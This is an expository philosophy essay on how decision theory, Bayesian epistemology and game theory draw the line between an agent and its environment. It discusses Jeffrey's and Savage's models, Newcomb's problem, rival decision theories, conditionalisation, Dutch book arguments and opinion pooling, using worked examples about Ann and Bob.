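Jeffrey saw no need for three separate categories. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he replaced states, consequences and acts with propositions, such as "it rains", "Ann catches the train" and "Ann sets the alarm". Each has a credence and a desirability, which measures how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. If a proposition *A* can come true in several mutually exclusive ways *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, its desirability is their average, weighted by how likely each would be if *A* were true:

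des(*A*) = Σ des(*A*ᵢ) × *P*(*A*ᵢ|*A*).

If Ann thinks she is as likely to set the alarm as not, the numbers from before give this list:

| Proposition | Credence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sets the alarm | 0.5 | 8 |
| Ann leaves it off | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ann catches the train | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| Ann misses the train | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Acts and events now appear side by side. If Ann's credence that she will set the alarm rose to 0.8, the desirability of setting it would still be 8, because the calculation assumes that she sets it.

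The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that derives credences and desirabilities from preferences among propositions. It suits anyone who regards an agent as one more physical system. Ann can have beliefs about her own acts, and even about her own credences, within the same set of propositions that describes trains and weather. She also need not rank anything she thinks impossible, since the modeller can leave out any propositions she is certain are false. Savage's model, by contrast, keeps Ann's acts out of her beliefs and requires her to rank acts she could never perform.

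Jeffrey's model has drawbacks of its own. The list does not show that Ann controls the first two propositions and not the last two, so the modeller has to add this information. Preferences are also harder to observe because, as Elliott notes, Jeffrey's preferences are desires rather than choices. An observer cannot watch Ann choose between catching the train and missing it. Jeffrey's theorem also determines an agent's credences less precisely than Savage's does.

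Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defended Savage against the charge of dividing the world into three kinds of thing. On Levi's reading, Savage only restricted which propositions get credences and which get utilities in a particular decision, so a proposition that describes an act in one decision can describe a state in another. For example, "Ann sets her alarm" describes an act when Ann is deciding whether to set it, but a state when Bob, who shares her bed, is deciding whether to set his.

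### Betting on yourself

Levi summed up his objection to credences in one's own acts in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguished two versions of this claim. The weak version holds that someone choosing among options cannot be certain which one they will take. The strong version, which Spohn and Levi both defended, holds that they cannot assign any probability to taking any of the options.

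One argument for the strong version is that bets cannot measure a person's credences about her own acts. A common way to measure people's credences is to see what they would pay for a bet. If Ann will pay up to £6 for a bet that pays £10 if it rains, her credence in rain is about 0.6. But suppose the bet is on whether she goes swimming, and she would rather stay at home but would swim for anything over £4. She should buy a £10 bet that pays £15 if she swims, since she can then swim and gain £5. She should refuse a £4 bet that pays £6, because a gain of £2 is not enough for her to swim. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so if her answers depended on her credence in swimming, they would be the same. They depend instead on the gain, so they don't measure how likely she thinks she is to swim.

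Rabinowicz accepted that bets cannot measure these credences but denied that this disproves their existence. Offering Ann the bet changes what she is likely to do, much as a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, but the tea still had a temperature before it was measured.

Levi also argued from the weak version. Suppose Ann prefers setting the alarm, and a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays £10 if she sets it. She can set it and collect, so she would pay any price up to £10. If that price measures her credence, she is certain that she will set the alarm. But on the weak version, something she is certain not to do is not an option for her, so leaving the alarm off is not an option. Principles of rational choice would then have nothing to rule out.

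Rabinowicz replied that Ann would pay £10 only for the bet combined with setting the alarm. If she had any doubt that she would set it, she would not risk £10 on a bet that could at best return her money. Levi answered that if both decisions are hers to make now, this doubt cannot arise, and if she does not control the alarm, she is predicting rather than deliberating. Levi's answer seems right about his own case, but it depends on treating the Ann who bets and the Ann who sets the alarm as a single chooser.

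Levi also conceded that a deliberating agent could have credences in her own acts without contradicting herself, but he thought them useless. Rabinowicz suggested a use for them. If Ann thinks she is very unlikely to take an option that looks unattractive anyway, she can spend less time considering it.

### The gap in Ann's beliefs

Another objection is that Spohn's principle makes credences vanish and return for no good reason. Ann may be 90% sure on Monday that she will order coffee on Tuesday, and quite sure on Wednesday that she did, but according to the principle she has no credence about ordering coffee at the moment she orders it. Alan Hájek (2016) argued in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that such gaps would damage the foundations of Bayesian theory, including the rule for revising credences in light of evidence.

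The gaps in an agent's credences also extend beyond her own acts. In an example adapted from Hájek, Ann is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and Bob will worry if and only if she goes to Iraq. While she deliberates, she can have no credence that Bob will worry. Her neighbours can, even though she presumably knows more about her plans than they do.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common. Their example is a detective who was 75% confident at lunchtime that the butler did it, then found new evidence and is now pacing the garden. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she has not yet arrived at a new one. They suggest that when Ann deliberates, she is likewise updating her credence about what she will do.

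They also take from the philosopher Richard Moran a deeper reason why deliberation displaces prediction. When somebody asks Ann whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her beliefs. Similarly, if the owner of a guest house asks whether she will have toast this morning, she considers whether toast would be nice, not how often she has ordered it. If the owner then asks whether she expects to order toast this morning, Ann can only treat this as the same question about toast.

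Ann's phone could treat what she will eat as a separate question from what she should eat. Using a record of her past breakfasts, it might predict a 70% chance of toast while she is still deciding. If Ann and her phone together count as the agent, that agent does have a credence in its own act. Liu and Price allow this use of the word "agent", but on Moran's notion of agency the phone is outside the agent because it does not share responsibility for the decision, regardless of whether it is in her pocket or her skull.

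The American philosopher James Joyce holds that credences in one's own acts are essential to free choice, and so seems to disagree with Spohn and Levi. In his account, Ann becomes more confident that she will set the alarm as she sees more reasons to do it, and she has decided when she becomes certain. The belief is self-fulfilling, so she may ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. But Joyce also thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I will probably do this, so I should". In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price compare this account with Frank Ramsey's view that, while I am considering an act, whether I will do it is not a question of fact for me to investigate, because I can make it true or false. They conclude that Joyce calls a "belief" what Ramsey would call an intention, and that both philosophers think deliberation displaces ordinary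 prediction from evidence.

This diagnosis explains much but not all of the dispute. Hájek objects to gaps in an agent's credences, whereas Katia Vavova, in a reply to him, describes the thesis as a claim about which evidence it is rational to take into account. Ann could have a credence in her own act and still be wrong to let it influence her decision, so someone could accept Vavova's version of the thesis and reject the one Hájek attacks.

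### Whether to call your mother

What someone ought to do can depend on whether they treat their own later act as something to predict or something to decide. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a person who has reason to phone their mother but can predict from past calls that they will say something cruel. If the cruel remark is a fact about their situation, like a bad phone line, they should not call. If it is up to them, they should call and be kind, and citing the prediction as a reason not to call looks like an evasion.

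Savage would have let Ann choose the whole plan at once. He treated a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy, so "break the egg into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast" is one act, and "call and be kind" would be another. Levi rejected this in general. He thought Ann's choices later in the call are not yet options for her, and she can predict them as she would predict anyone else's. Ramsey also thought people could ask whether they would manage to keep something up, but "only by dissociating one's future self".

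Savage's agent is Ann throughout the phone call, whereas Levi's is Ann at the moment she picks up the phone. For Levi, the Ann who loses her temper ten minutes later is part of the environment. Spohn's remark about control gives a way to choose between the two treatments. If Ann can keep her temper by deciding now to do so, the plan to keep it is an act. If her past resolutions have failed, a model that treats the plan as an act leaves out an important obstacle.

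### Newcomb's problem

Ann makes that prediction about herself. In a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, someone else has already predicted her choice and acted on it. Ann sees a transparent box containing £1,000 and an opaque box containing either £1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. The predictor has been right about 99% of the people who took one box and 99% of those who took both.

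| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Takes both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

If Ann takes only the opaque box, the chance that it contains the million is 99%, so she can expect 0.99 × £1,000,000 = £990,000. If she takes both, the chance is 1%, and she can expect 0.01 × £1,000,000 + £1,000 = £11,000. But the money is already in place, and taking both boxes gives her £1,000 more whether or not the opaque box contains the million.

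The second argument has the same form as the absurd argument for leaving the alarm off. But setting the alarm helps to bring about the better column, whereas Ann's choice of boxes cannot change what the predictor did yesterday. Her choice only reveals information about her that the environment already contains.

Levi denied that this is a proper decision problem. He took the predictor's accuracy to mean that 99% of its predictions come true, which is not enough to give the figure of £990,000. Suppose the predictor faces 10,000 people and expects only 100 of them to take one box. Of those 100, 99 take one box, but so do 99 of the 9,900 it expected to take both. Only half of the people who take one box therefore find the million. To work out her own chances, Ann needs a credence in each prediction, and by Spohn's formula this gives her a credence in her own choice. The objection does not apply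 if, as above, the predictor is right about 99% of the people who make each choice. Ann then has the two conditional credences from the start, and Rabinowicz argued that someone can have these without any credence in the act itself.

### Three places for the predictor

According to causal decision theory, an agent should do whatever would cause the best results. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the rule as

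*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*K*) × *u*(*A*, *K*),

where each *K* is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. In the alarm example, these are the three kinds of sleeper. In Newcomb's problem there are two: the opaque box is full whatever Ann does, or it is empty whatever she does. If her credence that it is full is *q*, taking one box is worth £1,000,000 × *q* and taking both is worth £1,000 more. The theory keeps Savage's boundary but defines it by causation, so the environment is everything that Ann's act cannot affect. The prediction belongs there with the weather, however much it reveals about her.

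The main objection is that people who follow this advice end up poorer. Those who take one box leave with £990,000 on average, while those who take both leave with £11,000, and everyone knows this beforehand. Defenders answer that the predictor has arranged to reward one kind of person, and that anyone who took one box and found it full could have had another £1,000 by taking both. This is a good answer to the question of what to do once the boxes are in place, but it gives Ann no reason to be glad that she is the kind of person who takes both.

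Causal decision theory's recommendations can also be unstable. In a case called Death in Damascus, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death has reliably predicted his choice and will be waiting for him there. When he leans towards Aleppo, he has evidence that Death is there, so Damascus looks better, and when he leans back the evidence reverses. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) replies that a rational agent need only use all the evidence about what its acts would cause, even if it is sure to regret whatever it does.

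Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory against a challenge from the philosopher Adam Elga in which the laws of nature, rather than a person or a machine, play the part of the predictor. If the laws and the distant past together determine what Ann does, a state that describes both settles her act. Savage's requirement that any act be possible in any state then fails, although Ann cannot cause the laws or the past to be different.

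Evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey's formula expresses, recommends the act that would be the best news. For Ann, this is taking one box, which has an expected value of £990,000, against £11,000 for taking both. The theory does not distinguish what her act causes from what it merely indicates, so when she supposes that she takes one box, she revises her beliefs about everything connected with that choice, including yesterday's prediction. Her act is therefore part of the world as evidence, and all that remains of the boundary is the list of propositions she can make true.

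The usual objection to evidential decision theory is that it can imply that people should avoid the symptoms of a problem they cannot affect. Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a love of pears, and pears themselves are harmless. Eating a pear would be evidence that Ann has the gene, so she should apparently eat an apple, even though this would not protect her. Evidential theorists reply that Ann already knows how much she likes pears, so eating one gives her no further evidence about her genes. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem relied on inclinations that Ann can notice in herself, then by the same reasoning her choice would give her no further evidence about the prediction, and she should take both boxes.

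Jeffrey came to think that people facing Newcomb's problem could not see themselves as choosing freely. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) rejected this view. He argued that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her act that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. He concluded that Newcomb's problem is a real decision and a counterexample to evidential decision theory.

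Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, moves the boundary instead. It treats the agent as a decision procedure, something like a mathematical function, rather than a body at one time. If the predictor worked by modelling Ann's reasoning, her procedure ran in its model yesterday and runs again in her head today. She should choose the output that would be best wherever the procedure runs, which means taking one box. She should also eat the pear, because the gene doesn't run her procedure. The theory gives the same answer as evidential theory about the boxes and the same answer as causal theory about the fruit.

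The theory's main difficulty is that it needs some way to tell where a procedure is running. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 that no physical fact settles which function a system computes, since this depends on how somebody interprets its symbols. Also, a predictor that simulates Ann's reasoning in detail contains her procedure and one that guesses from her home town does not, but somewhere between them a tiny change in the predictor's method would have to reverse the theory's advice. The theory also requires Ann to reason about what would follow if a function had a different output from the one it has. There is no agreed method for this, and it resembles asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13.

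The three theories also disagree about cases in which two people are each other's predictors, a possibility the philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979. Suppose Ann and Bob are in separate rooms. Each can take or leave £1,000, and each receives £1,000,000 if the other leaves the money. Joyce (2016), in *Causal decision theory*, sets out the standard argument for a similar case with a twin, which is that your choice will not affect your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you do better by looking after yourself. On causal theory, Ann should therefore take the £1,000. On evidential theory, she should leave it if her own choice is strong enough evidence of Bob's. On functional theory, she should leave it if she and Bob decide by the same procedure, because they are then making one choice in two rooms, even if each keeps their own winnings. But Ann and Bob disagree about fruit and the chance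 of rain, so they may not share a procedure. If they don't, then on functional theory Bob's choice is part of Ann's environment and she should take the £1,000.

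## Bayesian epistemology: whose beliefs have to cohere

Many Bayesian philosophers study an agent that has credences, receives evidence, and revises its credences by a rule, but never acts. Because the agent has no options, they don't have to ask whether it can have credences about its own acts, and its only contact with its environment is the evidence it receives.

The standard rule is Bayes's rule, which philosophers also call conditionalisation. If *P*₀ stands for the agent's credences before it learns *E* for certain, and nothing else, and *P*₁ for those afterwards, then for any hypothesis *H*

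*P*₁(*H*) = *P*₀(*H*|*E*) = *P*₀(*H* and *E*) ÷ *P*₀(*E*).

For example, Ann has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that tonight's radio forecast will be for rain. She thinks rain is 90% likely if the forecast is for rain and 15% likely if it isn't, which fits her overall credence, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. If the radio forecasts rain, her credence in rain should rise to 0.9. In effect, she deletes every possibility without a rain forecast and scales up the rest, keeping their ratios the same.

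### Temperature, reading or glance

The rule doesn't specify what *E* is. Suppose Ann wants to know whether it is freezing outside and looks through the window at a thermometer. Beforehand, her credence that it was freezing was 0.5, and she thinks the thermometer shows a temperature below zero on 90% of freezing evenings and 10% of other evenings. This evening it shows minus two.

If the modeller takes Ann's evidence to be the temperature itself, the thermometer works like one of her sense organs, and she becomes certain that it is freezing. If her evidence is the reading, the thermometer belongs to the environment, and her credence rises only to 0.9. The modeller can also take her evidence to be the experience of seeing a minus sign. Then the window, the evening light and her eyes also belong to the environment, and she needs a credence about how often they mislead her.

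An agent whose evidence is the temperature cannot later discover that the thermometer was broken, because conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1. Treating an experience as the evidence avoids this problem, but the agent then needs many more credences to start with. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that your evidence is everything you know and nothing else. On that view, where the line falls depends on what Ann knows, so the temperature is part of her evidence on evenings when she knows it.

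Richard Jeffrey, who put acts and events on a single list of propositions, also proposed a rule for evidence that makes nothing certain. Suppose dusk is falling and Ann gets only a glimpse of the thermometer, which leaves her 70% confident that it shows a temperature below zero. No proposition she could easily state captures exactly what she saw. Jeffrey's rule starts instead from her new credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on:

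*P*₁(*H*) = Σ *P*₀(*H*|*E*ᵢ) × *P*₁(*E*ᵢ).

Ann's credence that it is freezing becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

Under Jeffrey's rule, the modeller doesn't have to describe the experience, but the rule takes 0.7 as an input and provides no way to judge whether it was a sensible response to the glimpse. Hedden points out in *Time-Slice Rationality* that any change of credence fits the rule if each possible world counts as a separate *E*ᵢ. A blow to the head would then count as evidence. The modeller therefore still has to decide which propositions experience can affect directly, and that list now marks the boundary between agent and environment.

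It also becomes harder to say when two people have the same evidence. Suppose Bob glances at the thermometer too, but his credence beforehand that it would show a temperature below zero was only 0.2. If the glimpse is an instruction to adopt a credence of 0.7, he should end up agreeing with Ann. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) describe an alternative in which evidence is an instruction to change the ratio between two credences. Ann's odds went from 1:1 to 7:3, so the glimpse multiplied them by 7/3. It should multiply Bob's odds of 1:4 by the same factor, which gives 7:12, or a credence of about 0.37. This seems the better account, because Ann's 0.7 depends partly on what she expected before she looked.

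### The bookmaker's argument

Conditionalisation governs how credences change. The usual argument that credences should obey the rules of probability is about betting. Suppose Ann had a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. She would regard £6 as a fair price for a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays £10 if it doesn't. If she bought both, she would pay £12 and get back £10 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

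The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the reasoning for why an agent's credences should obey the rules of probability. Credences determine which bets the agent finds acceptable, and if they violate the rules, some set of acceptable bets guarantees a loss. Bruno de Finetti called credences "coherent" if they allow no such set of bets.

Many people have found the last step unconvincing. As the philosopher David Christensen (1996) reports, they point out that no clever bookmaker knows their credences and can force them to bet. The best answer is that the bets only reveal an existing fault. Ann's credences commit her to valuing a pair of bets at £12 when together they are obviously worth £10, and this is a mistake even if she never gambles.

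This answer doesn't remove an objection that Christensen had raised in 1991. Ann's actual credence in rain is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4. A bookmaker sells Ann a £10 bet on rain for £6 and buys the same bet from Bob for £4.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, who bought the bet for £6 | +£4 | −£6 |
| Bob, who sold it for £4 | −£6 | +£4 |
| The couple | −£2 | −£2 |

The couple loses £2 for certain, but Ann and Bob merely disagree about the weather, and neither is irrational. If one person had priced the bet at both £6 and £4 at the same moment, we would say that person's beliefs were faulty. The bets and the loss are the same in both cases, so the argument works only if we already know which beliefs belong to one agent. The loss may give Ann and Bob a practical reason to agree on a price before they bet from their joint account, but it doesn't show that either should think differently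 about rain.

Ordinary logic also leaves open whose beliefs have to cohere. Believing a claim and its opposite is a fault in one agent but not in two people who disagree, and in some puzzling cases it is unclear how many agents there are. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden (2019) rejects several criteria for deciding this. He concludes that there are vastly more agents than we usually suppose, and that our purposes determine which of them are worth assessing. On this view Ann and Bob are each agents, and the pair may well be a third agent that is incoherent about rain. We usually have no reason to criticise the third. Hedden's view resembles Ross's view that economists may treat as an agent whatever helps them predict, except that Hedden is concerned with criticism rather than prediction.

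### Ann today and Ann tomorrow

The philosopher David Lewis extended the betting argument to changes of belief. Suppose Ann keeps the credences she had before the forecast, including 0.9 in rain if the radio forecasts it, but would in fact move only to 0.7 on hearing the forecast. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her two bets today:

- For £9, she can buy a bet that pays £10 if it rains. She gets her £9 back if the radio doesn't forecast rain.
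- In a side bet, she wins 80p if the radio forecasts rain and loses £1.20 if it doesn't.

Both bets look fair to her. If rain is not forecast, she gets her £9 back and loses £1.20 on the side bet. If rain is forecast, she now values the rain bet at only £7, so the bookmaker buys it back at that price. She loses £2 on that bet and wins 80p on the side bet, again losing £1.20 overall. If she had planned to move to 0.9, as conditionalisation requires, she would have wanted £9 for the rain bet, and the scheme would have failed.

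The scheme works because Ann buys something for £9 today and sells it for £7 tomorrow. The couple lost £2 on the same trade, with Bob as the seller instead of Ann's later self. Anyone who thinks this shows a fault in Ann but not in the couple has to explain why a person must agree with her future self but need not agree with her partner.

The same bets support a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Reflection requires your credence in *H*, on the supposition that you will later have credence *n* in *H*, to be *n* now:

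*P*₀(*H* | *P*₁(*H*) = *n*) = *n*.

People should sometimes adopt now the beliefs they expect to hold later. If Ann learns that she will be optimistic about her health once she opens an envelope of test results, she may as well be optimistic now. But if she expects to be drunk by midnight and confident that she can drive home safely, she should not be confident of it at dinner. She also expects that in ten years she will be unsure what she had for breakfast today, but that gives her no reason to be unsure now.

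The earlier scheme becomes a betting argument for reflection if the bookmaker replaces "the radio will forecast rain" with "Ann will have credence 0.7 in rain". Reflection is plainly false as it stands, so Christensen thought the argument for conditionalisation was doubtful too. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani tries to separate the good betting arguments from the bad. She counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose money however we interpret the claims in them, much as a contradiction is false whatever its terms mean. By this test the argument for the rules of probability succeeds and the one for reflection fails, but Mahtani leaves conditionalisation undecided.

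One repair limits the reflection principle to cases where you don't expect to become irrational or lose evidence. Hedden accepts that this version is true but thinks it is too narrow, because Ann should defer to a weather forecaster who knows more than she does for the same reason she should defer to a future self who will know more.

### Only the present moment

Hedden therefore holds that rationality applies to a person at a moment, or "time-slice". On his view, what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times, and memories matter only as part of your present state of mind. He also holds that your opinions about your own past and future beliefs should play the same role in your thinking as your opinions about other people's beliefs. The philosopher Sarah Moss has defended a similar view.

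One of Hedden's cases, from Frank Arntzenius, is about a traveller to Shangri La. A fair coin determines whether the traveller goes by the mountains or by the sea. Anyone who arrives by sea has that memory replaced at the gate with a false memory of the mountains. Suppose the traveller goes by the mountains. On the road, the traveller is rightly certain of the route. After arriving, the traveller would remember the mountains either way, so the credence in having come that way should fall to 0.5. But the traveller has learned nothing, and conditionalisation can't lower a certainty.

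This disagreement is also about where evidence enters the agent, but here the issue is whether past experiences still count as evidence. If a traveller's evidence includes everything they ever saw, it still includes the view from the mountain road. If it includes only what is present to their mind now, yesterday's view belongs to the environment, and the traveller has to infer it from a memory. Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. If Ann is certain today that she had cereal, conditionalisation requires her to stay certain forever that she had cereal on this day.

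In another case, a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and creates one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. Hedden argues that we can know what the Los Angeles duplicate should believe without settling this, because we need only that duplicate's present evidence. But conditionalisation links the duplicate's credences to the woman's only if they are the same person.

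On this view, the betting argument for conditionalisation begs the question. Hedden compares a person's earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players end up worse off if each makes the choice that is better for them individually. The earlier and later Ann each accept the bets that look fair to them and together lose £1.20, though neither has reasoned badly.

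Hedden still needs to explain what is wrong with a physicist who changes theories during the day without any new evidence. He prefers to explain this by saying that a given body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. There is a single rational starting point *P*, and your credence in *H* should always be *P*(*H*|*E*), where *E* is all the evidence you have at the time. The physicist's evidence stayed the same, so it did not support at least some of the opinions held that day. If evidence only accumulates, this rule produces the same changes as conditionalisation. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, describes such proposals as attempts to explain away norms of belief over time, using rules for a single moment that mimic them.

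Doing without persons in this way requires strong commitments. If Ann and Bob have the same evidence about the weather but different credences, at least one of them falls short of ideal rationality. Christensen's claim that neither is irrational could be true only if their evidence differed, and Savage's view that reasonable people may draw different credences from the same evidence would be wrong. Hedden also admits that attempts to identify the one rational starting point with a few formal principles have failed. He mentions a less demanding alternative, that nobody should now be disposed to abandon their credences without new evidence. By this standard we could criticise Ann today for planning to move to 0.7 without new evidence, and we would not need to compare her credences with anyone's tomorrow.

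Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At each instant the arrow is in one place, but it doesn't follow that it never moves. Likewise, your state of mind at each moment may settle what you ought to believe then, while other standards apply only to stretches of time. A policeman's order not to move is a standard of this kind, because nobody can break it in an instant. Podgorski suggests that such standards govern processes, above all reasoning. A series of lightning strikes to the head could change someone's credences exactly as conditionalisation requires, but that person would not have reasoned well.

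This also gives Podgorski an answer to the case of the duplicates. His answer depends on whether one mental state caused the next in the right way, which we can establish without deciding who is identical to whom. Hedden replied in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that there may be standards for reasoning, but any such standards derive from more basic standards for single moments.

Podgorski's point about lightning seems right, and it is hard to see how a view of isolated moments could replace it. But causal links between thoughts can run from one person to another. When Ann and Bob work out their budget aloud, some steps of the reasoning happen in her head and some in his. If standards of rationality apply to processes, they may apply to that conversation too.

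### One credence for two people

Ann and Bob could protect themselves from Christensen's bookmaker by betting with a single shared credence. A pooling rule combines the members' credences into one set for the group. The obvious rule is averaging, which gives the couple a credence of 0.5 in rain.

Averaging credences causes trouble when evidence arrives. Ann has credence 0.6 that the radio will forecast rain, and if it did, her credence in rain would be 0.9. Bob has credence 0.2 that the radio will forecast rain, but he doesn't trust it at all, so his credence in rain stays at 0.4 whatever it forecasts.

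| | Forecast, rain | Forecast, dry | No forecast, rain | No forecast, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Bob | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Suppose the radio forecasts rain. If the couple averaged their credences first and now update the average, their joint credence in rain is 0.31 ÷ (0.31 + 0.09) = 0.775. If each updates first and they then average, it is (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.65. The first figure is higher because Ann thought this forecast more likely than her partner did, so averaging first gives more weight to her credence in rain given the forecast.

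Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective credence that the product would cause harm was above some threshold. With these numbers and a threshold of 0.7, the board would be liable under one order of calculation but not the other.

A couple that simply averages its current credences whenever it bets can also lose money for certain. Before the forecast, the couple will pay £7.75 for a £10 bet on rain that is refunded if rain is not forecast. If rain is forecast, they will sell the bet back for £6.50. A side bet that wins 75p if rain is forecast and loses 50p if it isn't looks fair at their average credence of 0.4 in a rain forecast. Together, these bets lose them 50p whether or not rain is forecast, even though Ann and Bob each follow conditionalisation perfectly. Hedden's defence of a person's separate moments would help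 them little, since they adopted a shared credence in order to act as one agent.

A group can average its members' probabilities, with a weight for each member, either before or after conditionalising on new evidence. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that the two orders give the same result in every case only if one member gets all the weight. Otherwise they give the same result only when the members agree either about how likely the evidence is or about what would follow from it.

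The statistician Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that the two orders agree if each person's weight is multiplied by the credence they gave to what happened and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Ann gave the forecast 0.6 and Bob gave it 0.2, so their equal weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and their pooled credence is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775. Elkin and Pettigrew find this natural, because Ann now has the better record of prediction. But her record concerns the forecast, and Bob may still be right that the radio is useless. The couple would have to give his view of the radio less weight because he predicted the forecast less well.

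Another solution is geometric pooling. For each of the four possibilities, the couple multiplies Ann's credence by Bob's and takes the square root, then rescales the four results to add up to 1. This works because conditionalisation leaves the ratios between the surviving possibilities unchanged, and the group's ratios depend only on the members' ratios. After a rain forecast, Ann's odds on rain are 9:1 and Bob's are 2:3. Multiplying 9 by ⅔ gives 6, and the square root of 6 is about 2.45, so the couple's odds are 2.45:1 and its credence is 0.71. The couple gets the same result if it pools first and then conditionalises on the forecast. The rule also works for Jeffrey's uncertain evidence, provided that the same glimpse of a thermometer multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount.

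The drawbacks of geometric pooling are harder to spot. The result depends on how finely the couple divides up the possibilities. If the couple pools only "rain" and "dry", its credence in rain before the forecast is 0.5, but if it pools the four possibilities in the table, it is 0.41. If either person has a credence of zero in a possibility, the couple's credence must also be zero. For example, if Bob thought rain impossible, the couple would have to think so too, however confident Ann was.

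Geometric pooling can even change a probability on which everybody agrees. In an example from Russell and colleagues, half of a company's board gives an anvil factory a ⅔ chance of success and a balloon factory ⅓, and the other half reverses these figures. All the directors think the two outcomes are independent, so they put the chance that exactly one factory succeeds at ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 5/9. The geometric pool gives each of the four combinations ¼, so the board's credence is only ½, and it may turn down a bet that every director likes.

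In that example, the refusal saves the board money. If it used plain averages, it would pay $20,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. A year later, once it knew whether the anvil factory had succeeded, it would pay another $18,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 in the one case where the first bet would not. It would spend $38,000 in total to receive $37,000. The directors also agreed less than they seemed to, since half of them expected anvils to succeed and the other half expected balloons to.

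No other formula would avoid this choice. Russell and colleagues proved that, for two people, no pooling rule can fit conditionalisation, treat both members alike and always preserve a credence they share. A rule can fit conditionalisation and treat them alike if it ignores most of what they think. For example, the group can fix its starting credences and update them only on what its members become certain of. But if Ann and Bob both became more confident of rain without being sure, the group's credence would not change.

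It is also doubtful that a group should always preserve agreement. Suppose two equally good doctors are 97% and 96% confident that a dose is right. If they reached these views from different evidence, the pair together should probably be more confident than either. Multiplying their odds would give about 99.9%. But if both had read the same chart, multiplying would count it twice. The right way to pool their credences therefore depends on where each doctor's evidence came from, which can't be determined from their credences alone.

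A more cautious couple could represent its opinion by the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of one number. It would pay no more than £4 for a £10 bet on rain and sell one for no less than £6, so Christensen's bookmaker could not make his profit. When the forecast came, the couple could update each credence in the range separately, and the order would no longer matter. But on the utilities Ann and Bob share, carrying an umbrella is better if the chance of rain is above 0.5 and worse if it is below, so the range doesn't determine whether they should take one.

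## Game theory: other choosers as players or as part of nature

A game-theoretic model contains players and Nature. Each player has strategies, which are complete plans for any situation that may arise, and payoffs, which are the player's utilities for the game's possible outcomes. Nature makes the chance moves, such as shuffling the cards, according to probabilities specified in the model. It has no payoffs, so the players' actions give it no incentive to change those probabilities.

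A modeller can often treat the same event as either a player's choice or a move by Nature. Suppose a greengrocer worries that a rival will cut prices. If the modeller only assigns the price cut a probability of 0.3, the rival is part of Nature. The rival becomes a player if the modeller specifies its costs, its profits and the prices it can choose. In both models the rival is part of the greengrocer's environment.

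Savage designed his model of choice for what economists call games against nature. Sugden says that in these problems it is as if a natural force chose the state without regard to the chooser's preferences, opportunities or actions. This describes rain, but not Bob when he is trying to beat Ann at a game.

### Heads seven times in ten

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each hide a penny under a hand and then uncover them at the same time. If the coins match, Ann wins Bob's penny, and if they differ, Bob wins hers.

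| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | Ann +1, Bob −1 | Ann −1, Bob +1 |
| Ann shows tails | Ann −1, Bob +1 | Ann +1, Bob −1 |

Suppose Ann's credence that Bob will show heads is 0.7. Showing heads is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 of a penny to her on average, and showing tails is worth −0.4, so she should show heads. If a machine were turning up the other coin, she would need to know nothing more. But if Bob can work out what Ann believes, he can predict that she will show heads, and he will show tails, so she will lose a penny. Any credence other than one half has the same weakness, because it gives Ann a reason to favour one side, which Bob can exploit.

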